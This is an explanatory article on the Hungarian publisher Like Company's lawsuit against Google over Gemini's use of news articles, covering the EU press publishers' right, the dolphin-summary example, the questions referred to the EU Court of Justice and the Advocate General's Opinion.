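# Like Company v Google: the Hungarian lawsuit over Gemini and the questions referred to the EU Court of Justice

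## The press publishers' right and how Gemini answers questions about the news

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of free, advertising-funded news sites, sued Google Ireland in Budapest, alleging that Google's chatbot, first Bard and later Gemini, had reused its articles without permission. The Budapest Környéki Törvényszék, the court hearing the lawsuit, paused it and referred four questions about EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which handles them as Case C-250/25, *Like Company v Google Ireland*.

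The Court of Justice had not ruled by the start of December 2026. One of its advocates general, Maciej Szpunar, delivered his advice, the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), on 3 November, and the judges then began deliberating. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, still listed the case as under deliberation in late November.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), this is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court. The Advocate General thinks that Gemini's use of articles in its answers can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, but that EU law generally allows companies to train AI models on protected texts. Reuters, in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), reported the Opinion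 as a defeat for Google, which fits only the first conclusion.

### The right in Article 15

Like Company relies on the press publishers' right rather than the ordinary copyright in its articles. EU lawmakers created this separate and much newer right in Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), usually known as the CDSM Directive (for "copyright in the digital single market"). Member states must write a directive's rules into their own law, so the Budapest court applies a Hungarian provision, which it has to interpret in line with the EU text.

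The reasons for this press publishers' right are given in the directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. News aggregators and media monitoring services had built part of their business on reusing press publications, and publishers were finding it hard to sell them licences. A newspaper contains the work of many journalists and photographers, each with their own copyright. As long as the law did not recognise the publisher as a rightholder too, licensing and enforcement were "often complex and inefficient", according to recital 54. The new right is meant to reward the publisher's own contribution of organisation and money.

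Article 15(1), which the legal website IPPT reproduces in *Article 15*, requires member states to give publishers two rights "for the online use of their press publications by information society service providers". This wording limits who can sue, whom they can sue, and for what.

Under recital 55, only publishers based in the EU have the press publishers' right. A publisher must be established in a member state, and its main place of business, central administration or registered office must also be in the EU. News agencies count as publishers when they publish press publications themselves. An American newspaper with no such base does not have the right, even if it or its journalists hold copyright in its articles.

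A press publication is a collection that consists mainly of journalistic writing, though it may also contain photographs, videos and other material. It has to meet three conditions in Article 2(4):

- It forms one item of a newspaper, magazine or similar title that comes out periodically or that the publisher regularly updates.
- Its purpose is to give the general public information about news or other topics.
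- A service provider publishes it, in any medium, on its own initiative and under its own editorial responsibility and control.

The recitals list news websites among the examples of press publications. The definition excludes scientific journals, as well as blogs that are not initiated, edited and controlled by a publisher. Although a press publication is defined as a collection, the publisher's right is not limited to the copying of whole issues. Under recital 58, the use of single articles or parts of publications can also matter.

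Publishers can enforce the right only against providers of information society services, such as search engines and news aggregators. The EU defines these as services normally supplied for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the recipient's individual request. A rival newspaper that reprints an article on paper may infringe the journalist's copyright, but it does not infringe this right, which covers only online uses. Lawmakers wrote the provision in 2019 with aggregators in mind but did not name any technology, so a court can now ask whether it covers chatbots. Szpunar concludes that fetching articles to answer a user's question is an online use of a press publication, but that training a model on them is not.

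Article 15 gives press publishers two existing rights from the InfoSoc Directive (Directive 2001/29/EC), the EU's general copyright law for the internet.

One is the right of reproduction, in Article 2 of that directive. Reproduction means copying, and it covers direct and indirect copies, temporary or permanent, "by any means and in any form", of all or part of a publication. A copy that sits in a server's memory for a second can qualify, even if no one reads it.

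The other is the right of making available to the public, in Article 3(2). It covers giving the public access to a publication "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". This includes an ordinary web page but not a live radio bulletin, because the listener cannot choose when to hear it.

A company can reproduce an article without making it available, for example by copying it to its own server and showing it to nobody. This matters for chatbots, which may copy a page internally and then display something rather different.

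### What the right leaves free

Article 15(1) itself sets three limits on the right. One is that the right does not cover hyperlinks, so a chatbot that answered every question about the news with only a list of links would be unlikely to infringe it. A link placed under a paragraph of text is also exempt, but the paragraph itself may still infringe the right.

The right also does not cover "individual words or very short extracts". The directive sets no word limit. According to Recital 58, such small uses might not undermine the publisher's investment, but courts should not read the exclusion so broadly that the right becomes ineffective. A headline is harder to classify under that guidance than a single word or a full paragraph.

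The right also does not cover private or non-commercial uses by individual users, so a person who asks Gemini about the news and reads the reply at home does not infringe it. Google probably could not rely on this exception, because it applies to individual users and Google is a company providing a service.

The most important limit on the right in this case comes from recital 57 rather than Article 15 itself. Under that recital, the right should not extend to "mere facts reported in press publications". If a local site reports that a bridge reopened on Monday after repairs costing four billion forints, anyone may repeat the day and the sum. The publisher can protect only the form of expression, meaning the particular way the publication presents those facts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, the Advocate General draws the line there because the right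 protects the investment in producing the publication and should not give publishers a monopoly over the news. A chatbot's answer will often be a paraphrase, which repeats all the facts and an uncertain share of the presentation, and most of the argument about Gemini's answers concerns that share.

Article 15(3) also applies the ordinary copyright exceptions in the InfoSoc Directive to the press publishers' right. Among other things, they cover quotation for purposes such as criticism or review, and certain temporary copies made during a technical process.

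Journalists keep their own rights in their articles, and a publisher cannot use Article 15 against them. If a publisher has only a non-exclusive licence to a work, it cannot use Article 15 to stop anyone else with a valid licence from using that work. Article 15(5) also entitles journalists to an appropriate share of what publishers earn from online services through this right.

### Two years, counted from January

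The press publishers' right expires two years after publication, counted from 1 January of the following year. Protection therefore lasts between two and three years, depending on the publication date. An article published on 10 March 2023, for example, was protected until the end of 2025. Article 15 does not protect publications that first came out before 6 June 2019.

The rule matters for Like Company because its lawsuit concerns uses that it says took place between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. Any of its articles from 2022 or later would have been protected at the time of any use by Gemini in that period. Articles from 2021 lost protection at the end of 2023, partway through the period, and articles from 2020 or earlier had lost it before the period began.

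The short term of the right matters little to a publisher in a dispute with a service that deals in today's news. The right would be much less useful against the training of a language model, which typically draws on many years of text from the web. Article 15 would no longer protect most of an old newspaper archive, although the authors' copyright in the same articles would usually still be in force.

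### One question, from prompt to answer

Gemini can draw on a news article in two quite different ways, and the Budapest court asked about both.

The chatbot runs on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical structure with a huge number of adjustable values, that generates text. Training sets these values before anyone uses the chatbot. Software feeds the network passages from an enormous body of text, has it predict the next fragment of each passage, and adjusts the values slightly to bring the prediction closer to the actual fragment. After a great many repetitions, the network can produce fluent text on most subjects. Any one article usually has only a tiny influence on the values, although models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text nearly word for word.

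Training has a cut-off date, so it cannot supply the answer when someone in Szeged asks why the trams are not running this morning. Gemini therefore uses retrieval, which engineers also call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) or grounding. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release describes it as collecting information from the web in real time to make the answers more accurate and reliable.

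In a typical system of this kind, software first turns the question into one or more search queries. It picks out a few promising pages, such as a local news report about a damaged overhead cable, and obtains their text. The system then places that text, or the relevant parts of it, next to the user's question in the input to the LLM. The system may now contain a technical copy of the article, which the user does not see.

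The LLM generates a reply from the question and the fetched text. It may give the bare facts in a sentence, for example that a cable broke at six and the operator expects service to resume by noon. It may also follow the report closely, with the same order of events, telling details and some of the same phrases. The reply often includes links to the pages. Someone who asks the same thing an hour later may get an answer based on a newer report.

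Retrieval does not change the LLM's internal values. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, notes in its comment on the case that the data used in retrieval does not generally become part of the model's learning process. A publisher could therefore keep its articles out of training and still find them in Gemini's answers, or the reverse.

Both acts in Article 15 could occur in the tram example. Fetching the report may reproduce it by making the technical copy. The reply may be another reproduction if it takes over enough of the report's form of expression, and showing such replies to users may make the report available to the public. In the Advocate General's view, the outcome depends on how the chatbot obtained the article and what its answer takes from it.

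Google collects web pages using bots, programs that visit websites and copy their contents automatically. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, cites point 227 of the Opinion, which states that the same Google bots serve both the chatbot and Google Search. Blocking them may therefore affect how a site appears in the search results.

### The exception for text and data mining

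Article 4 of the EU's CDSM Directive allows anyone to copy protected material for text and data mining without permission, provided that the material is lawfully accessible, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Article 2(2) defines text and data mining as any "automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns, trends or correlations. Material that a publisher has put on the open web can count as lawfully accessible.

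The rightholder can opt out by expressly reserving the use. For content on the open web, recital 18 accepts only reservations by machine-readable means, among which it counts metadata and a website's terms and conditions. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, an article on the legal publisher's copyright blog, explains the practical upshot: a rightholder can prohibit commercial mining with metadata of the robots.txt type. Robots.txt is a small file on a website that tells visiting bots which pages they should leave alone. (Research organisations have a separate exception, in Article 3, with no such opt-out.)

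Article 4 expressly applies to the press publishers' right, so it could defeat a claim by Like Company about copying. But it excuses only reproductions and extractions, not making content available to the public, so a company that lawfully copied an article to analyse it could still infringe by displaying it. The definition of text and data mining dates from 2019 and does not mention generative AI, which left room for dispute over whether training an LLM counts as mining.

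### Who decides what

The case came to the Court of Justice as a preliminary reference, a procedure that lets a national court suspend its own case and ask what a piece of EU law means. Like Company proposed the reference. According to OPI, the Greek copyright authority, the Budapest court agreed because LLMs had raised a new, unresolved legal issue. The Court of Justice received the reference on 3 April 2025 and held its hearing on 10 March 2026.

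Courthouse News reported that a lawyer for Like Company told the judges at that hearing, "We are deciding the future of quality journalism." The judges' formal task is much narrower, which is to interpret the directives. Szpunar cautions that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of what AI will bring about.

An advocate general is a member of the Court who independently proposes a legal solution before the judges deliberate, but takes no part in the judgment. The proposal is not binding, but the Court often follows such opinions, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German trade report on the case. This Opinion is therefore a reasonable but uncertain guide to the judgment. Szpunar discusses several matters that he considers hypothetical in this lawsuit, partly to help the Court if it disagrees that they are hypothetical, and he warns that some of his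 views on them are provisional. He gives this discussion as the reason for the Opinion's unusual length of 239 points.

Once the Court of Justice has ruled, the lawsuit goes back to the Budapest court. That court must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law, as must any other national court in the EU that faces a similar problem, so publishers elsewhere have an interest in the case. The Budapest court, not the Court of Justice, will decide whether Google infringed Like Company's rights. Its judges will have to look at particular articles and answers, starting with one about dolphins in Lake Balaton.

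## Like Company's claim and the answer about dolphins in Lake Balaton

The example at the centre of the lawsuit comes from balatonkornyeke.hu, one of Like Company's several web portals, which covers Lake Balaton, Hungary's largest lake, and its surroundings. The company's advertising revenue depends on visits to its portals, according to the *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's official summary of the Budapest court's request. If someone gets the news from a chatbot and never opens the page, the company earns no advertising revenue from that person.

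The publisher loses very little each time a chatbot replaces a visit. *BudaPestkörnyéke.hu népszavazási/választási bannerzóna árjegyzéke*, an undated letter from Pálmai to Hungary's State Audit Office, lists the company's prices for political banners on another of its portals, Budapestkornyeke.hu, at 150 to 400 forints per thousand views. The list has ten banner positions inside an article, five at 350 forints and five at 180, so a reader who saw one banner in each would bring in 2.65 forints, less than one euro cent. The Balaton site may charge more or less, but at similar prices a chatbot would have to replace a great many visits before the publisher noticed.

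Some copyright scholars doubt that the site does much journalism of its own. In *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU*, a post on his blog TechnoLlama, the law scholar Andres Guadamuz reports that the dolphin article is 579 words long. Balázs Bodó, the professor who tracked it down, thought it consisted of summaries of other websites, newspaper pieces and television interviews. Guadamuz agreed, and found no named authors and no page on the site that looked original. He found it strange that the company would attack a practice it apparently engaged in itself.

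Guadamuz is also one of the six scholars who wrote a later, Google-funded study of the case. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026) describes the same article differently, as unique to Like Company's site and containing details that few others had reported. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a compilation of other people's reporting may still exist in that form on only one site. The CDSM Directive's definition of a press publication does not require a publisher to have found the news itself. Szpunar addresses Like Company's status when he considers whether the Court should accept the reference, and he concludes that the request is admissible overall.

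### The article, the prompt and the answer

Like Company's article, published on 21 July 2023, reported that Kozsó, a well-known Hungarian singer, still hoped to put dolphins in an aquarium next to the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the marketing news site PPC Land's detailed account of the Opinion, reports that he wanted freshwater dolphins and had held this dream for more than 20 years. Like Company's article also referred readers to other items on the company's sites about Kozsó's stay in hospital, his interests, a prison sentence he had served in the United States and a fine for stealing electricity.

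Someone later asked Gemini for a summary, in Hungarian, of the article on balatonkornyeke.hu about Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into the lake. The prompt was more specific than most people's questions about the news, since it named the site, the singer, the animals and the lake, and referred to one particular article.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest, Gemini gave a detailed response that included a summary of information from Like Company's sites. The digest does not reproduce the response, but Rijo gives its main details, which compare with the article as follows.

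| | The article | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Kozsó wants to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton | The same |
| Where the dolphins would live | An aquarium next to the lake | A special pool on the Tihany peninsula |
| Size | No figures | 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water |
| Public reaction | None | Some critics fear that the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment |

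The figures for the pool are inconsistent. A pool measuring 25 by 15 by 5 metres would hold 1,875 cubic metres, while 1,000 cubic metres would fill it to a depth of only about 2.7 metres. A journalist could make the same mistake, but the article contained no measurements to get wrong.

In the Opinion, as Rijo quotes it, Szpunar finds that the answer "contained a series of statements finding no basis in that publication". His examples are the pool, its size and the public's reception of the project. A loose paraphrase might turn an aquarium for dolphins into a pool, but it is harder to see how it could produce the measurements or the critics.

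Bonadio and colleagues nevertheless write that the answer "accurately recapitulated the key information" in the article. That is hard to reconcile with Szpunar's list or with Google's pleading before the Budapest court that Gemini had made up most of the response.

The matching part is weak evidence of copying because the prompt already contained it. A model that had never seen the article could have repeated that Kozsó wanted dolphins at Lake Balaton. Details that were not in the prompt, such as the 20-year dream or the fine for stealing electricity, would be much better evidence if the answer contained them. Google accepts that the answer refers to some of the facts in the article.

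### Who asked, and when

Nobody has publicly established who typed the prompt. Rijo, describing the Opinion, attributes it to an unknown user. TechnoLlama attributes it to Like Company, as do Bonadio and colleagues, who present this as a fact that the Budapest court established. The Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the reference does not identify the user.

Like Company is still a plausible guess for who wrote the prompt. The copyright specialist Paul Keller points out in Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* that whoever wrote it already knew about the article. Someone who knows about an article and where to find it can simply read it, so if Like Company wrote the prompt, it did not lose a reader through this particular answer. The answer could still show what Gemini would produce for other people who asked.

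The date of the answer is also unknown, which makes it harder to tell where its content came from. Bonadio and colleagues assume that Gemini 1.0 produced it. The training data for that version stopped in February 2023, five months before the article appeared, so the model could not have been trained on the article. This reasoning is sound if they have the right version, but a later version might have produced the answer.

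Keller reaches the same conclusion without relying on a version number. Training a large model usually takes months, and its training data usually ends well before its release. The article appeared within the period covered by the claim, so it is unlikely to have been in the training data. Keller thinks the chatbot almost certainly retrieved the page through Google Search and summarised its text. Szpunar is a little more cautious, accepting only that Gemini has "presumably" used Like Company's articles to answer users.

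The invented details do not rule out retrieval, because a chatbot can fetch a page and still add things that are not on it, especially if it got only part of the text. A record of the pages Gemini fetched for this prompt would be far better evidence than the wording of the answer.

Guadamuz tried the same prompt on several chatbots in 2025. Claude, Perplexity and DeepSeek did not provide the summary. ChatGPT wrote 215 words and Gemini 235, about two fifths of the length of the article. According to TechnoLlama, Guadamuz saw no sign of direct copying in either. These were new answers, probably from newer models, so they cannot show what the disputed one contained. Responses to the same prompt can also vary this much, which makes it hard in practice to prove what a chatbot displayed months or years earlier.

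### What Like Company claims

Like Company wants the Budapest court to find that Google Ireland, the Alphabet subsidiary that provides Gemini to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, infringed its rights by reproducing its press publications electronically and making their content available to the public. It also argues that Google infringed its reproduction right by training the chatbot. The EU Court of Justice's digest of the reference records a request for a finding of infringement but no claim for a specific sum.

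Like Company confirmed at the hearing in Luxembourg that it does not claim copyright in the articles, according to Rijo. Some early commentary, including Guadamuz's, described the lawsuit as a copyright claim as well, which is no longer accurate. Leaving copyright out probably makes the case easier for a site with no named authors, because Like Company would otherwise have had to show that the text was original and that it had acquired the rights from whoever wrote it.

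The digest of the reference gives 7 February 2024 as the end of the alleged infringement, while the Court of Justice of the European Union's later press release gives 31 May 2024. Neither document explains the difference. Google renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February 2024, so the earlier date may mark the last day of the old name, and Like Company may have later extended its claim to cover the new one. CMS's *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2025), an entry in the law firm's case tracker, also gives the February date and notes that the lawsuit's start date is not public.

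The starting date, 13 June 2023, is also odd, because it falls 38 days before the dolphin article appeared. In Wolters Kluwer's post, Keller suggests that one of the dates is probably wrong. But the dates are consistent if the claim covers many articles, as Like Company presents it. According to Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*, Like Company's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, told the judges in March 2026 that the dolphin answer was only one illustration of a wider problem. He said Google used the company's publications continuously throughout the period, without consent or payment.

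The Budapest court also observes that different responses may display different parts of a publication, and that someone could combine them to obtain more of the content.

At the hearing, Like Company's allegations concerned not only the Gemini chatbot but also Google Search, AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above Google's search results) and AI Mode (a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union heard Like Company's submissions* (2026). The press release on the Opinion mentions only Gemini.

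The company first argues that the answer shows Gemini "knew" the publication, meaning it had accessed the content. The invented details weaken this argument but do not refute it.

It then argues that Google took more than the "individual words or very short extracts" that Article 15 exempts. In its view, a service may use no more than an article's title without permission. It also rejects defining a very short extract as a proportion of the whole publication, because a service could then take more from longer texts without a licence. This is a reasonable objection to a percentage rule, but it does not show that everything beyond the title should require a licence. The directive exempts very short extracts without mentioning titles, so it does not obviously support so strict a limit.

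Like Company argues that if a service can display content for free in a way that goes beyond mere references, publishers lose money and Article 15 no longer serves any purpose. *First AI copyright case reaches the CJEU*, a note by the law firm Peterka & Partners, similarly reports the complaint that Gemini's summaries undermine a business that depends on advertising.

Like Company agreed to let search engines display its content, but it denies that this agreement extends to the chatbot's answers, and points out that Google paid it nothing for them. Szpunar also rejects the idea that publishers of free articles have implicitly agreed to this use. Like Company further argues that Google is communicating the content to the public whether it appears in a chat window or on a page of search results.

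Like Company argues that the chatbot was trained on works by Hungarian authors, and that the amount and relevance of the data went beyond what the exception allows. Courthouse News reports that the company added at the hearing that the place of training should make no difference, because a technology company could otherwise avoid EU law by moving its servers abroad.

### What Google answers

Google asked the Budapest court to dismiss the whole claim. It argued that Hungarian law does not apply to the training because it did not train the chatbot in Hungary or on Hungarian hardware. This argument would not defeat the complaint about the answers Gemini displays to users in the EU.

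Google denies that it reproduced anything or made anything available to the public through Gemini's answers. It relies on the concept of a "new public" in the Court's case law. Anyone on the internet could already read the dolphin article for free, so Google argues that the chatbot's answer reaches no one the publisher had not already reached. Google also argues that anything Gemini took was short enough to fall within the limit for very short extracts. If the Budapest court rejects all of these arguments, Google relies on the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining.

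Google also uses the chatbot's mistakes as a defence. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the pleadings, Google argues that the answer was not identical to the article. Google says the answer referred to some of the facts, which anyone may repeat, and that most of the rest was "hallucination", the usual term for false information that an AI model makes up. It concludes that the answer cannot be a copy, since so much of it came from somewhere else.

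Google's argument that little of the answer was true has some force, because Like Company's right is in its publication, which did not contain the critics or the pool measurements. But adding invented material to a text does not undo any copying. If Gemini had repeated three paragraphs of the article word for word and then made up a fourth, the first three would still be copies. The argument therefore depends on what the rest of the answer took from the article, and Szpunar doubts that it took enough to infringe.

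Google also describes Gemini as a creative tool rather than a database. It says Gemini collects data through Google Search and can display a modified version of an article if the user has supplied the original in the prompt. The point about user-supplied text does not fit the dolphin example well, because the user named the site and the subject but did not paste in any of the article. If Gemini had the article's text when it answered, it must have fetched it.

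Finally, Google argues that Article 15 should balance compensating publishers for their investment with respecting users' freedom of expression and information. It says that requiring courts to consider that investment for every extract would conflict with the principle that a service provider need not check, on its own initiative, the pages its search results link to. That principle seems to fit a list of links better than text that Google's own system has written.

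At the hearing, Google's lawyers relied more on how a language model works. They explained that Gemini predicts one word after another, so it may sometimes produce a passage that already exists elsewhere. Judge Octavia Spineanu-Matei asked whether Google therefore acknowledged a risk that models memorise text. Google's lawyer Albrecht Conrad conceded that nobody could completely exclude such outcomes, according to Courthouse News. Chance might well explain a stock phrase that appears in both an answer and an article, but it would be a poor explanation for a series of particular facts about Kozsó's life that the user had not mentioned.

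Conrad also told the judges that the Hungarian proceedings contained no evidence of Gemini reproducing a specific article. Like Company alleges continuous use over nearly a year, but the dolphin answer is the only example it has produced, according to Rijo.

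## The four questions the Budapest court referred

The Budapest court referred its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union while the parties were still determining the subject matter of the dispute, as Like Company had asked. According to the Court's official summary of the referral, the company argued that both sides needed to know how the Court interprets the law on such a new technology before making their arguments, because they could not make them later in the proceedings. That is a sensible reason to ask early, but the timing probably also explains why the referral contains so few facts about what Gemini did.

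The Budapest court decided to refer the questions on 10 March 2025. The Court of Justice received the decision on 3 April that year and held a hearing on 10 March 2026. Hengeler Mueller (2026), which represents Google, announced after the hearing that Szpunar would deliver his Opinion on 3 September. Electron Libre's *AI and copyright* reported that the case was facing delays, and the Opinion came two months late, on 3 November. Covington lawyers, writing on the firm's blog Inside Privacy, had expected a judgment by late 2026. That now looks unlikely, since Courthouse News reported in March that the judgment would come several months after the Opinion.

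The Budapest court told the Court of Justice that the relevant Hungarian provisions are essentially identical to the EU rules. An interpretation of the directives should therefore largely settle what the Hungarian law means.

Questions 1 and 4 concern the answers that Gemini displays to users, and Questions 2 and 3 concern training.

### Questions 1 and 4: Gemini's answers

In Question 1, the Budapest court asks whether a chatbot's answer is a communication to the public if it displays text partly identical to a press publisher's web page. The court cites Article 15(1) of the CDSM Directive and Article 3(2) of the InfoSoc Directive, which contains the right of making available to the public. If so, the court also asks whether it matters that the chatbot "merely predicts the next word on the basis of observed patterns".

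Google disputes two assumptions in the wording: that the answer repeats some of the article's text, and that the repeated text is long enough for Article 15 to protect it. The dolphin answer does not clearly fit the wording because it was a summary, and a summary can follow an article closely without repeating any of its sentences. Inside Privacy paraphrases Question 1 as covering text that "closely resembles" a press publication, which would include a close summary, but the Budapest court's wording is narrower. If the Court of Justice simply answered yes to the question as written, it would still be unclear whether a paraphrase can infringe.

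If the Court of Justice answers yes, that would support the part of Like Company's claim about making its articles available, but the company would still have to show the Budapest court that Gemini's answers contained enough of its text. A no would defeat that part of the claim regardless of how much text the answers contained.

The follow-up question about word prediction matters because Google's lawyers argue that a model may produce an existing passage by chance. If the Court considers the method of generation relevant, Google could argue that displaying such a passage does not communicate the publisher's article. Otherwise, the text that users see is what matters.

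Question 4 concerns reproduction under Article 15(1) of the CDSM Directive and Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive. The Budapest court asks whether there is a reproduction "on the part of the chatbot service provider" when a user gives the chatbot an instruction that matches the text of a press publication or refers to it, and the answer displays some or all of the publication.

Those last words raise the issue of who makes the copy, the user who asked for it or the company whose system produced it. The Budapest court may have included prompts that match an article's text because of Google's argument about user-supplied text. A user who pastes in an article has already copied it. The dolphin prompt referred to an article but did not quote it, leaving the system to find the text.

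A yes to Question 4 would make Google responsible for copying in Gemini's answers even when a user requested it. If the Court says no, it might decide that such an answer is not a reproduction. Like Company's complaint about the displayed text would then depend only on the right of making available. The Court might instead decide that the user makes the copy, which could leave publishers with nobody to sue, because Article 15 exempts private and non-commercial uses by individual users.

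Neither question mentions retrieval or the technical copy it may involve. This need not limit the judgment, because the Court of Justice often rewords a national court's questions to give it a useful answer. Szpunar examines both the technical copy and the chatbot's response.

### Questions 2 and 3: training

In Question 2, the Budapest court asks whether training a chatbot's LLM is an act of reproduction under the same two provisions as in Question 4. The court describes the model as built on "the observation and matching of patterns", which lets it learn to recognise patterns in language.

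This description leaves out the step that most obviously involves copying. Before training a model on an article, the developer usually has to collect the article and store it with the other training data. Szpunar analyses the stages before and during training separately from the trained model. This division is better because a developer could make copies while preparing the data even if the finished model contained none.

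If training involves no reproduction, Like Company's complaint about training fails. The Court of Justice then does not need to answer Question 3, because the Budapest court asked it only in case the answer to Question 2 was yes.

In Question 3, the court asks whether the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive covers the copying of lawfully accessible works for training. A yes would help Google but would not necessarily end the dispute, because the exception does not apply where the rightholder has validly opted out, and the question does not mention an opt-out.

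If the Court ruled that Article 4 does not cover model training, many commercial developers who copy protected texts in the EU for that purpose would probably need licences. Like Company would still have to show that Google had used its articles for training, and to overcome Google's objection that Hungarian law does not apply to training carried out outside Hungary.

In a Wolters Kluwer post on the case, Keller calls Question 3 "the billion-euro question". But Szpunar advises the Court to reject Questions 2 and 3 as hypothetical, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and he does not regard training as an online use.

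### What critics found wrong with the request

In a comment by Mezei, Kretschmer, Margoni and Peukert in the May 2026 issue of the journal *IIC*, the European Copyright Society calls Like Company's complaint plausible but the reference "factually murky". It says the Budapest court confuses chatbots, LLMs and search engines. The society says it receives no funding or instructions from interested parties.

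The Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the request contains several examples of this confusion:

- It lists Google Search as one of Google's generative AI chatbots, alongside Gemini.
- It describes Gemini itself as an LLM, although the chatbot is a service that runs on one.
- It equates the pattern matching used in training with "string searching", a term that normally means looking for an exact sequence of characters, as a word processor does when someone searches a document.
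- It states that Gemini is not an information retrieval system, and then that Gemini uses the Google Search database to collect data.

The last example is the most serious, because it obscures the role of retrieval. The Budapest court appears to have taken much of its description from Google, whose pleadings contain similar statements. Some of the confusion could also have come from condensing the request or translating it from Hungarian.

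In its request, the Budapest court states clearly that Gemini can display the content of a protected press publication when a user asks for it directly. It adds that when a chatbot quotes a longer passage from a web page, it highlights the page so that users can click through to the source. These statements describe the service in general and do not establish what the dolphin answer took from the article.

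The European Copyright Society also complains that the Budapest court does not consistently identify the press publishers' right as the right at stake. Question 1 refers to communication to the public, the broader right that the InfoSoc Directive gives authors, although Article 15 gives publishers only the right of making available. Question 3 refers only to "works", the usual term for what authors create, although Article 4 also covers other protected material.

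The outcome can depend on which right applies, because the press publishers' right is narrower than copyright and expires much sooner. An answer about authors' works might therefore be of little use to the Budapest court.

Keller focuses on the confusion between training and retrieval. In Wolters Kluwer's post, he calls the connection between the training issue and the facts "spurious at best", because he attributes the chatbot's answer to retrieval. He compares the summary to what Google Translate produces when given a web address. In both cases, an AI model turns the page's content into something the user requested. He sees presentation as the main difference, since Google Translate tries to preserve the original site's structure and context, while the chatbot shows its summary in its own window.

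The comparison helps explain the technology, but it does not show that either service is lawful. In one respect, translation takes more from the article, since it carries over the whole text. Keller leaves the legal status of chatbot summaries to others. He worries that a court that misunderstands the technology could restrict what people may do with publicly available pages. He also wants the Court to rule on text and data mining in a case that actually involves training.

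Like Company pleaded that the training infringed its rights, so the Budapest court had to deal with that part of the claim. But it could have asked for evidence that Google had used the company's articles before it asked whether such use was legal.

The European Copyright Society recommends that the Court, if it accepts the reference, consider Questions 4 and 1 together. It also warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which mostly foreign multinationals supply AI as a service, without settling whether creators consent or how they share in the revenue. The warning is a prediction about markets rather than an interpretation of Article 15, and more licensing would not in itself conflict with the purpose of the press publishers' right.

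### Why Szpunar would still accept the reference

Szpunar considers the request "admissible overall" after examining two problems that affect all four questions, namely Like Company's status and the vagueness of the request. Under settled case law, the Court of Justice presumes that a national court's questions are relevant. It can refuse to answer if they plainly have nothing to do with the lawsuit, if the problem is hypothetical, or if the national court has not supplied the facts and law needed for a useful answer.

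Like Company's status matters because only publishers of press publications have the right in Article 15, so if the company were not one, no ruling on chatbots could help it. Scholars who looked at the Balaton site questioned how much original journalism it contained, but the Budapest court calls the company a news media publisher that principally published "literary works of a journalistic nature". That phrase is almost identical to the wording in the CDSM Directive's definition of a press publication.

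The Court of Justice normally accepts the national court's account of the facts. *First AI case on copyright* (2026), the English version of an article for the Hungarian news site portfolio.hu, likewise treats proof of whether Gemini repeated Like Company's article as a matter for the Budapest court. That court can therefore still examine Like Company's sites more closely when the case returns. If it finds that they are not press publications, Like Company loses even if the Court of Justice interprets Article 15 generously.

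The vagueness is a bigger problem for the training questions than for the others. The request identifies an article, a prompt and an answer that the Court can consider under Questions 1 and 4, but it identifies no article that Google used for training. Consistent with this difference, Szpunar would answer only the questions about the chatbot's answers. He takes them in the order that the European Copyright Society recommends, with reproduction before making available.

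### The hearing in Luxembourg

The Court heard the case in its Grand Chamber of 15 judges, led by its president, Koen Lenaerts. Octavia Spineanu-Matei is the rapporteur, the judge who prepares the case and drafts the judgment. The hearing lasted six hours, according to IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026), although this European Commission news item wrongly describes Like Company as a Slovak publisher.

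Gyula Rátz, on behalf of Like Company, presented the case as a test of whether publishers have any bargaining power left when AI tools answer readers directly. *First AI case on copyright* reports that the publisher's side also argued that if chatbots take away publishers' revenue and the publishers go bankrupt, the chatbots will have no content left to show either. This argument concerns the future of the news business and does not help determine how much of one article an answer may reuse.

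Google's lawyers explained word prediction and argued that Gemini neither stores nor reproduces protected news articles (Preiss, 2026, *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*).

Both points mainly concern what the model learned in training. They are a much weaker defence of answers based on retrieval, because the model may then have the article's text in its input. According to *First AI case on copyright*, the hearing also covered the chatbot's searches for current information on the web, which give it another way to reproduce a publisher's content.

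Hungary, five other member states and the European Commission also took part. The member states mainly supported Like Company, according to the same article. Tech Jack Solutions' *Europe's Top Court Holds First-Ever Generative AI Copyright Hearing*, which relays a report by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes sharply different positions among the member states, the Commission and the parties. Both accounts could be true if the governments favoured the publisher for different reasons, but neither is detailed enough to confirm this.

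The Commission thought that only a small part of the reference was admissible, because some questions were hypothetical and unrelated to the facts. Szpunar later took a similar but apparently somewhat more generous view. The Commission also regretted that only a publisher was suing and that the authors were not part of the case.

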